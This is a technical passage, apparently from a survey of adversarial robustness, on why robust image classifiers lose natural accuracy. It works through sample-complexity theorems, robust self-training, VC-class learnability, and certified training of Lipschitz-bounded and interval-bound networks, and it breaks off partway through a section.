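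For classes with infinitely many members, class stability alone is not enough. The scores $w\tanh(x)$ with $w = 0.001$ and $w = -0.001$ have nearly identical parameters and the same decision boundary, but give opposite labels everywhere except at $x = 0$. Von Berg and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the average size of the score to exceed a fixed positive minimum. They prove a similar bound for the ratio of this average to the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the class stability.

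To test whether stability rises with size, they trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, from 128 to 2,048 units wide, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they also trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They trained each network until it labelled at least 99% of its training images correctly. They then used several $\ell_2$ attacks to find the shortest perturbation that changed the network's label for each test image, and averaged the lengths.

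On CIFAR-10, class stability and natural accuracy both generally rose with network width and then levelled off. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling-off in stability to the finite stability of the most accurate classifier available, beyond which more stability would reduce accuracy. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% natural accuracy. Von Berg and colleagues did not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, so we cannot calculate from these experiments how much robust accuracy was gained for each point of natural accuracy lost.

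The measurement method may also contribute to the plateau. A length of 2.0 was recorded whenever no attack up to that length succeeded, which happened mostly for the largest networks and would flatten the top of the curve. The law itself does not explain the plateau. An eight-layer network of the greatest width has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$, and the theorem's upper limit on stability is still rising at that size.

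Training time can hide the effect of width. On MNIST, the stability of the eight-layer networks at first fell as they grew wider. But the narrowest networks had trained for longer, needing up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy while the widest needed only two, and longer training keeps increasing the margins. When every network was trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

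### Separated data that require enormous networks

A classifier with about $nd$ parameters can be stable around $n$ training examples, but stability around every input the distribution can produce may require far more parameters, even when the data are separated. In Nakkiran's second construction, for example, each input contains $n$ random bits $z$ and one extra value, $\varepsilon g(z)$, where $g$ is a fixed function from bit strings to 0 or 1. The label is $g(z)$, and the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\varepsilon < 1/2$.

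A linear classifier can read the label from the extra value and make no natural errors. The attacker can set that value to zero whatever the label, so a robust classifier has to compute $g(z)$ from the bits. This is always possible in principle, because different strings differ by 1 in at least one position, so rounding recovers them. But if $g$ is a random function, any program that runs in less than exponential time does barely better than guessing under attack.

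There are $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of $n$ bits, and a network architecture with $p$ 32-bit parameters can represent at most $2^{32p}$ of them. Most of these functions therefore need about $2^n/32$ parameters, which is 34 billion for 40 bits. In 2022, Li and colleagues proved that neural networks can need a size exponential in the data's dimension to classify separated data robustly.

Both results concern the worst case. Nakkiran considers such a distribution unlikely in nature, and people recognise altered photographs without a table of every possible image. Still, the results show that separation between classes does not guarantee that a small robust network exists.

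### Why extra parameters can increase robust error

In these settings a stable and accurate classifier needs a large function class. But a large class also contains many unstable classifiers that fit the training data equally well, so training may not produce a stable one. This explains how the lower bounds can be consistent with Hassani and Javanmard's analysis of adversarially trained random-features models, which found that adding parameters can raise robust error.

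Even with two features and one training example, linear models that fit the data perfectly can differ greatly in their robustness and in their predictions on new inputs. Suppose the example is $x = (1, 1)$ with target 1. The coefficients $(1, 0)$ and $(10, -9)$ both fit it perfectly, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 can move the first model's prediction by 0.1 and the second's by 1.9. On the new input $(1,-1)$, the first predicts 1 and the second 19. *Architecture Selection via the Trade-off Between Accuracy and Robustness* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens in general when a linear model has more features than examples. With random features of $\pm1$, there are infinitely many perfect fits with high probability, and some have an arbitrarily large error on new data.

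Adversarial training favours some fits over others. Deng and colleagues prove that, for linear regression under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, adversarial training is equivalent to the LASSO, a standard method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the example, it would not select $(10,-9)$, because that sum is 19. The penalty also shrinks useful coefficients, as in the calculation with unlimited data, so choosing a stable fit may still reduce natural accuracy.

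Whether ordinary training finds the stable solution depends on the model. Von Berg and colleagues cite a proof by Bombari and colleagues that having enough parameters gives a smooth fit in one type of very wide network, whose weights barely move during training, but not in a random-features model. In their own experiments on synthetic Gaussian data with small variance, stability rose with width and then levelled off. At larger variances, it fell again for the widest networks, although all of them fitted the training data.

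Adversarial training can also fail to find a robust classifier that the network can represent. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data in which the two classes alternate in bands along each coordinate. Some coordinates had five bands, and others had seven and so required a more complex function to separate the classes. At small $\ell_2$ perturbation budgets, adversarially trained networks with two layers of 2,000 units used only the five-band coordinates, and scrambling the seven-band coordinates did not affect the networks' accuracy. At larger budgets, a classifier could still reach 100% robust accuracy, but only by using both kinds of coordinate. Adversarial training instead produced classifiers with 50% natural and 50% robust accuracy, no better than guessing.

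In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), image classifiers adjusted to compute more complex functions better withstood four attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. Simpler functions could do better against Pixle, an attack that uses only the classifier's output scores. The gains against the four gradient attacks may overstate the gain in stability, because a gradient attack can fail when the gradients become less useful to it, even if a small perturbation would still succeed.

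## Accuracy lost through limited training data

Training can return an inaccurate classifier even when the function class contains one that is both accurate and stable, because the training data is finite. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adversarial training can cause this loss of accuracy even if every perturbed example has the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the training set grew, which suggests that a shortage of examples causes at least part of the gap.

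### How correctly labelled points can make a fit worse

In one example, the input is a number $t$ and the correct output is $t$ rounded down, so the graph is a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the rest lie slightly above a whole number. Among the curves that pass through every training point, the learner chooses the one that bends least.

Suppose that the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that the correct output at each whole number is the number itself. The curve that fits these points and bends least is a straight line, which is also correct at 5, 6 and every later whole number. Now suppose the training data also include all inputs up to half a unit above each of the original inputs, with the same output as the original input, so that the correct outputs form a staircase. The curve must then be flat from 4 to 4.5, and it bends least afterwards by staying flat.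 At $t = 9$ it gives 4 instead of 9. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in a version of this problem, the ratio of natural error with the added inputs to natural error without them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps in the staircase.

The same thing happens in linear regression with three features. This example uses their design, with numbers chosen for illustration. The correct output is $x_1 + x_3$, so the true coefficients are $(1, 0, 1)$. The features are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances 1, 10 and 1. An attacker may add $(1, 1, -1)$ to the input or subtract it, which never changes the correct output. The only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$ with output 1, and the learner picks the shortest coefficient vector that fits it exactly.

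1. Ordinary training must set the third coefficient to 1 and leaves the others at zero. The model lacks the $x_1$ term, so its natural squared error is 1.
2. Adversarial training adds the perturbed input $(1, 1, 0)$, whose correct output is also 1. The first two coefficients must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$.
3. The first coefficient has moved halfway to its true value, but the second has moved from its true value of 0 to 0.5. Errors in the second coefficient matter ten times as much because that feature has ten times the variance. The natural error rises to $0.5^2 \cdot 1 + 0.5^2 \cdot 10 = 2.75$.

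For the general case, let $v$ be the part of the true coefficients that the extra points add to the fit, $w$ the part still missing, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features. The natural error changes by

$$-v^\top \Sigma v - 2 w^\top \Sigma v.$$

The first term never increases the error, but the second can when learning $v$ introduces errors in directions where the inputs vary a lot. In the example, the two terms are $-2.75$ and $+4.5$. If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the second term is zero and correctly labelled extra points never raise the natural error. The second term is also zero once the training points determine every coefficient, so enough data removes the loss of accuracy.

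### Robust self-training

Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to reduce this loss. Raghunathan and colleagues credit the method to three research groups that proposed it in 2019. The designer trains an ordinary model on the labelled examples, uses it to label the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both sets.

With unlimited unlabelled data, the linear version is restricted to models that fit the labelled examples and whose output no allowed attack can change. It selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. In the example, the first two coefficients must again add up to 1, but a change to the second now counts ten times as much as a change to the first, so the result is about $(0.91, 0.09, 1)$.

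| Training | Coefficients | Natural squared error | Squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| With the perturbed input | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression, robust self-training never has a higher natural error than the ordinary model. The allowed models are those that fit the labelled data and withstand the attack, and the true coefficients are among them. Robust self-training projects the ordinary model onto this set, measuring distance by the difference in predictions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the projection is at least as close to the true coefficients as the ordinary model was. The proof holds even when the ordinary model's labels are wrong, as they are here.

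*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an intuition for why self-training removes most of the accuracy loss in the staircase example. A straight line fitted to a few labelled examples predicts the correct labels for the other whole numbers, so the robust model can learn the overall slope from unlabelled inputs by using those predictions as labels.

Raghunathan and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabelled images. They measured robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

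| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% | – |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5.7 |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| Self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% | 17.0 |
| Self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% | 11.3 |

Self-training cut the natural accuracy lost to adversarial training from 7.9 to 3.4 points and also increased robustness. Part of this gain came from having more photographs. An undefended network trained on the same photographs reached 96.4% natural and 0.3% robust accuracy. Using that network as the baseline lowers the last two ratios to 12.7 and 9.4. The labels assigned by the ordinary model also mattered. A method that used the unlabelled photographs only to penalise unstable predictions reached 83.2% natural and 56.5% robust accuracy.

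At smaller budgets, adversarial training combined with self-training gave lower natural error than ordinary training at every training set size tried. Against rotations and small shifts, robust training alone raised natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding self-training raised it to 95.8%.

The theorem's assumptions do not hold for these networks, and some accuracy was still lost at 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data would remove this loss. Later defences have used synthetic images from generative models as extra training data.

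### How many more examples robustness requires

The extra data needed for robustness can grow with the number of features. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ in $d$ dimensions. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt d$, so a typical feature has a mean of size about 1. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get weights $w$, and classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $w^\top x$.

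One example has 10,000 features, each with mean 1 in the positive class and a noise level of 5, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5.

| Training examples | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | about 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | about 99.6% |

With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 5$. The errors from these noisy weights mostly cancel on an ordinary input, but they add up under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which moves the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the noise lets the attack move the score by roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The average score, $d$, exceeds this shift once $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

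Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough to keep natural error to at most 1% with high probability. For budgets $\varepsilon$ between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough to keep robust error to at most 1%. With fewer than a smaller constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly 50%, whatever its function class. At a fixed budget, increasing the dimension 100-fold therefore multiplies the number of examples needed for robustness by about ten, while one example is still enough for natural accuracy.

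The classifier with weights $\theta^*$ is both accurate and robust, so the only difficulty is learning it. Limited training data reduces robust accuracy but leaves natural accuracy high. The number of samples needed is modest compared with the number in the finite-sample guarantee of Morris and colleagues, which grows exponentially with dimension, because here the learner has to estimate a single direction instead of an arbitrary boundary.

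Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap between training and test data on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but on test images its robust accuracy was only 47% and its natural accuracy was about 87%.

The function class can change how many examples the learner needs. In a second model, every feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, as in Nakkiran's task. Linear classifiers again need up to order $\sqrt d$ examples for robustness, ignoring logarithms, but a classifier that first rounds each feature needs only one example. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed on that dataset.

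*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the Gaussian model and proves that order $\sqrt d$ unlabelled inputs can close the gap, confirming that the extra examples do not need labels. In the illustration above, a classifier trained on one labelled example would label almost all further inputs correctly, and averaging about nine of those inputs would make it robust. The theorem assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution, so it does not cover the altered copies of labelled images that methods of this kind often use instead.

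### Classes that a defender must leave to learn robustly

For some function classes, a learner that must choose its classifier from the class cannot find a robust one, however many examples it is given. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of a class's flexibility. A class shatters a set of $k$ inputs if it contains a classifier for each of the $2^k$ ways to label them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Classifiers that label points on a line positive above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative.

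In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that minimising training error comes close to the best classifier in the class, given enough examples. Montasser and colleagues show that this guarantee fails under attack even at VC dimension 1:

1. Take $3m$ inputs so far apart that an attacker cannot move any two to the same place. Every classifier in the class labels all of them positive.
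2. Each classifier also has $m$ hidden weak points, one near each of $m$ different inputs, where it answers "negative". The class contains one classifier for every choice of $m$ inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak point.
3. The VC dimension is at most 1. Two weak points of the same classifier always receive the same label as each other, and weak points of different classifiers are never both negative.
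4. Let the distribution contain only the $2m$ inputs around which one particular classifier has no weak points, all with positive labels. That classifier has no robust errors.
5. After $m$ examples, a learner has seen at most half of these inputs. It can return a classifier with no weak points near the inputs it has seen, but that classifier must still have $m$ weak points near others. The learner cannot know which of the others occur in the distribution, so on average at least half of the weak points do harm. The expected robust error is then at least 25%.

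However many examples a learner has, a large enough $m$ makes it fail. Montasser and colleagues combine these constructions for all $m$ into a single class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner must return a member of the class. In the example, an improper learner could take a majority vote of any three different classifiers. No two of them share a weak point, so the vote is positive everywhere and makes no robust errors. Natural accuracy is 100% throughout, so the restriction to proper learners affects only robustness.

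Restricting the class to classifiers that are easier to verify or interpret may therefore make the robust one impossible to find. Letting the learner combine classifiers by vote can solve this problem, but a vote among linear classifiers is generally not linear and may no longer be as easy to verify or interpret.

Montasser and colleagues also prove that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, whatever perturbations are allowed. The number of examples in their guarantee depends on the VC dimension $D$ and the dual VC dimension $D^*$, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. Since $D^*$ can be as large as $2^{D+1}-1$, this number can be exponential in $D$.

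Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this to linear growth in $D$. The algorithm draws many random samples from the training set, finds a classifier with the lowest robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. When the class contains a classifier with no robust errors, the vote's robust risk after $n$ examples is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

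$$\frac{D + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Each classifier may misclassify some point near many inputs, but these points vary with the training sample. So for most inputs, any one perturbation fools only a small share of the classifiers, and the vote remains correct.

The method needs a number of training runs proportional to $D^*$, and Montasser proves that this can be unavoidable. For some classes with $D = 10$, $D^*$ is 2,047. An algorithm that uses fewer runs than that can have a robust error above 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples it has. For linear classifiers, $D^*$ is about equal to $D$. The theorem assumes that each run exactly minimises robust training error, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates.

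### When more examples lower natural accuracy

More data can also make a robust classifier less accurate on natural inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) construct an example with several columns of points, each with a positive point at height $\mu$ and a negative one at $-\mu$. The learner sets the height of the decision boundary separately in each column to minimise robust training error, choosing the height nearest zero if several do equally well.

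Suppose the attacker's budget exceeds $2\mu$ but is too small to reach the next column. In a column without training examples, the boundary stays at zero and labels both points correctly. To withstand attacks on a positive example, the learner must lower the boundary below $-\mu$, which misclassifies the negative point in that column. With ten columns, expected natural accuracy is 95% after one example, about 67% after ten, and approaches 50% as the number of examples grows. Robust accuracy rises from 0 to 50%.

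As in the striped example, the distribution makes the final loss of accuracy unavoidable. More examples bring the learner closer to the best robust classifier, which has only 50% natural accuracy. Accuracy is high at the start because the tie-breaking rule happens to favour the correct boundary.

Min and colleagues find a similar effect for Gaussian classes with a loss that is linear in the classifier's score. Their learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and gives zero weight to any feature whose average is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. If a feature's true mean is 1, its standard deviation is 2 and $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the probability that it receives a weight of the correct sign is 46% after one example, 16% after 100 and less than 0.1% after 1,000. With enough data, the learner therefore almost always discards a feature that would have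 helped on natural inputs.

More data helps when the true mean is well above $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is just below the mean, Min and colleagues state that natural loss can fall, rise and then fall again as training data increases. The rise does not follow from their definitions, because whenever the mean exceeds $\varepsilon$, each extra example makes a weight of the correct sign more likely and one of the wrong sign less likely, so the expected loss can only fall.

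### The harm from fitting every example exactly

Fitting the training data exactly can reduce robustness even when the labels contain no noise. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study linear regression with more features than examples. The true coefficient vector has length 1, and the features are independent with variance 1. The attacker may move each input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to $\varepsilon$ in any direction that leaves the correct output unchanged.

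Let $A$ be the squared error of the coefficients along the true direction, and $B$ the squared length of their component in all other directions. The natural risk is $A+B$, and the risk under attack is

$$A + B + \varepsilon^2 B + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}B(A+B)}.$$

The attacker can exploit only $B$. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ times the squared length of the coefficients, reduces $B$ but increases $A$. For a large problem with four times as many features as examples and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give these values:

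| Model | $A$ | $B$ | Natural risk | Risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest exact fit | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 3$ | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Always predicts zero | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under attack, the exact fit does worse than a model that ignores the input. The penalty lowers adversarial risk by about as much as it raises natural risk. This trade-off comes entirely from having too few examples. With at least as many examples as features, an exact fit recovers the true coefficients and has no natural or adversarial error.

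In classification, avoiding an exact fit to the training data need not reduce natural accuracy. Donhauser and colleagues adversarially trained logistic regression models with eight features per example at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1. Adding a penalty or stopping training early lowered both natural and robust risk. Early stopping also increased the robust accuracy of small neural networks trained to distinguish ones from threes in a cleaned set of MNIST images.

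*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that these theorems do not rule out other exact fits that are more robust. Robust self-training found one in the three-feature example, but it needed unlabelled inputs. That fit had a squared error of 0.09 under attack, compared with 3.6 for the shortest exact fit.

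## Lipschitz-bounded networks and networks trained to be verifiable

Adversarial training can make a network harder to attack, but it doesn't prove that any particular prediction is stable. A designer who needs proofs can choose a function class for which they take little computation, such as networks whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction, or networks trained so that interval arithmetic can bound their outputs. Both kinds of network lose natural accuracy, but for different reasons.

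### Building a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A feed-forward network applies its layers one after another, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the constant of a linear layer $x \mapsto Wx+b$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

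For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certified radius based on the product would be 100 times too small.

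The simplest remedy is to divide each matrix by its largest singular value. This brings every constant down to 1, but the matrix may still shrink vectors in other directions. If each of ten layers halves a vector in some direction, the network shrinks it 1,024-fold, and the scores barely respond to that direction. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they only rotate or reflect, so all their singular values equal 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, group the ways of enforcing these limits into three:

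- The designer adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality to the training loss. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the limit is not strict.
- The designer computes each matrix from unrestricted parameters by a formula that guarantees the limit. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta-\theta^\top$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$, and training adjusts $\theta$.
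- The training algorithm moves only among orthogonal matrices, multiplying the current matrix by a small rotation at each step.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third method. It approximates each rotation with a few matrix multiplications and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

The activation functions between the linear layers must also stay within the limit. The common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1 but discards information. To compute $|x|$ as $\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, a network needs two linear layers with constants of $\sqrt2$. Rescaling both to 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves any certificate based on it. Designers therefore often prefer activations that preserve length, such as sorting values within pairs or taking absolute values. According to Brau and colleagues, ReLU networks can also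 approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The proofs they know of cover only functions with a single output, but classifiers with more than two classes normally have several.

Some popular layers, such as the attention layers of large language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Replacement layers with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for convolutional networks.

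### From a score gap to a safe radius

Let $F(x)$ be the vector of class scores, $L$ its Lipschitz constant in the $\ell_2$ norm, and $m(x)$ the gap between the two highest scores. If an attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the score vector moves by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. This reduces the gap most when the top score falls and its rival rises by the same amount, each by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$. The gap then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, so the label cannot change within the radius

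$$r(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For example, a network with two inputs and two classes could rotate its input and take absolute values:

$$u = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}x, \qquad F(x) = (|u_1|,\,|u_2|).$$

The matrix is orthogonal and the absolute value has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so $L = 1$. At $x = (1, 0.5)$, the rotated input is $(1, -0.5)$ and the scores are 1 and 0.5. The gap of 0.5 gives a safe radius of $0.5/\sqrt2 \approx 0.354$. No larger radius is safe, because moving the rotated input exactly that distance, to $(0.75, -0.75)$, produces a tie.

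The earlier bound $m(x)/(2L)$ would certify only 0.25. It assumes a separate limit on each score, so both scores can move by the full amount at once. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with all distances measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the divisor is $2L$ even when $L$ limits the whole score vector.

A large gap does not show that a prediction is robust unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plot the gap around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary 56-layer network and for a 1-Lipschitz one. The ordinary network's gap is 10.2 at the image but disappears within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

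The certificate also depends on calculating $L$ correctly. A standard method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates $L$ and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed published certifier that Tobler and colleagues exploited. It certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.58, but too many of these images had adversarial examples within that distance for that figure to be correct. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses in training, is another source of error.

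### Why the limit excludes no decision boundary

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) shows that limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not in itself reduce the classification accuracy a network can reach, though many researchers had attributed the lower accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to this limit. Every ordinary network $g$ (attention layers aside) has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and $g/L$ has a constant of at most 1. Dividing by $L$ changes no label, as von Berg and colleagues also point out, so both networks have the same natural accuracy and the same true robustness.

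Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 rules out some score functions but no classifiers, so the lowest possible natural risk in the inequality for restricted function classes stays the same. Béthune and colleagues prove that a 1-Lipschitz network can separate two classes without error if they are a positive distance apart.

They also identify the most accurate 1-Lipschitz function with the largest certificates. Its score is the distance to the Bayes classifier's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The score changes by at most one unit for each unit the input moves, and the certificate equals the true margin at every input. The average certificate is therefore the class stability of the Bayes classifier. Nobody can construct this function directly, because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

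### How the loss function sets the price

Accuracy falls when training demands larger margins than an accurate classifier can provide. Let $f$ be a 1-Lipschitz score for two classes, with labels $y = \pm1$, so that the certificate at $x$ is $|f(x)|$. The hinge loss charges for every correct score that falls short of a chosen margin $M$ and for every wrong one:

$$\max(0,\, M - y f(x)).$$

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Their labels are positive, negative, positive and negative, and they make up 30%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the data. Neighbouring scores can differ by at most 1. With $M = 0.5$, scores of $\pm0.5$ with the correct signs make the loss zero. With $M = 1.25$, zero loss would require neighbours with different labels to have scores 2.5 apart, which exceeds the limit. In each of the pairs (0, 1) and (2, 3), the solution with the lowest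 loss gives the more common input its full margin and misclassifies the rarer one.

| Margin demanded | Scores at the four inputs | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy, budget 0.4 | Certified accuracy, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 1.25, 0.25, −0.25, −1.25 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Both rows use the same function class. At a budget of 1, the larger margin raises certified accuracy by 70 points and lowers natural accuracy by 30. At a budget of 0.4, it lowers accuracy without any gain.

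The usual loss for training classifiers, cross-entropy, contains a similar setting, the temperature $\tau$:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

An unrestricted network can cancel any choice of $\tau$, the factor that multiplies its scores in the loss, by rescaling those scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. With the default $\tau = 1$, a correct answer with a margin of 0.2 has a loss of 0.60, barely below the 0.69 of an input on the boundary. Training therefore keeps enlarging the margins of easy examples instead of correcting mistakes. With $\tau = 50$, the same answer has a loss of almost zero, and the remaining mistakes account for most of the loss. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of these networks' reputation for low accuracy to the default value. Some other researchers divide the scores by a temperature instead, so a higher temperature requires a larger margin for the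 same loss.

As $\tau$ approaches zero, training maximises the average of $y f(x)$, in which certificates count as positive on correctly classified inputs and negative on mistakes. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that never overlap, every function that maximises this average has an error close to 50%.

They trained small networks, with 0.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 using cross-entropy, the hinge loss and a weighted sum of the hinge loss and $-yf(x)$. Changing the temperature, the margin or the weight moved the networks along a curve from high natural accuracy to high robustness. Hu and colleagues found the same effect at a much larger scale with a 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network on ImageNet. Its natural accuracy was 57.0% when trained for an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a budget of 1.

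Newer losses try to put the available margin where it helps certification. One adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2 L\varepsilon$, so the top class outscores it only if the certified radius exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces another, which reduces the reward for margins already well above the target.

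### What these networks can represent and what they learn

Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the Lipschitz limit does not stop a network from fitting a complicated pattern. But their small CIFAR-10 network reached only 88.2% natural accuracy on new images, even with its loss settings tuned for accuracy, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%.

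Part of the gap comes from the available architectures. An accurate ordinary network can in principle be rescaled to be 1-Lipschitz, but its certificates may be tiny and its exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Networks built from orthogonal layers have useful certificates, but there are fewer building blocks to construct them from. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

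Most earlier designs had at most 32 million parameters and underfitted even CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues tested larger LipNeXt networks on 400 ImageNet classes at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1. With 32 layers, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised natural accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Both accuracies rose, so the narrower networks had been limited by capacity as well as by the margin required by their loss. This agrees qualitatively with the laws of robustness, which link smooth fits to large networks. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers, at a width of 2,048, helped less, adding 1.7 points of natural accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

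A shortage of training images also limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised natural accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding images from a generative model raised the larger network to 88.2% natural and 54.9% certified accuracy, and a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% and 55.8%. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy.

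Béthune and colleagues trained networks on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and found that those with a higher loss temperature needed more images to close the gap between training and test accuracy. They also prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers that answer only when their score exceeds a margin $M$ have a finite VC dimension, whatever the size of the network. The bounds on this dimension grow as $(1/M)^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so halving the margin on CIFAR-10 multiplies them by $2^{3072}$. The bounds show why requiring a margin makes learning possible, but they give no practical estimate of how many images are needed.

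### Following a box through a network

Interval bound propagation starts from the box of inputs that an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can reach, with one interval per input value. It then computes an interval for every value in each layer from the intervals in the previous layer, until it reaches the final score. If the score's interval lies entirely on the correct side of zero, the attacker cannot change the label.

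Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give the rules. If a box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, a linear layer turns it into a box with

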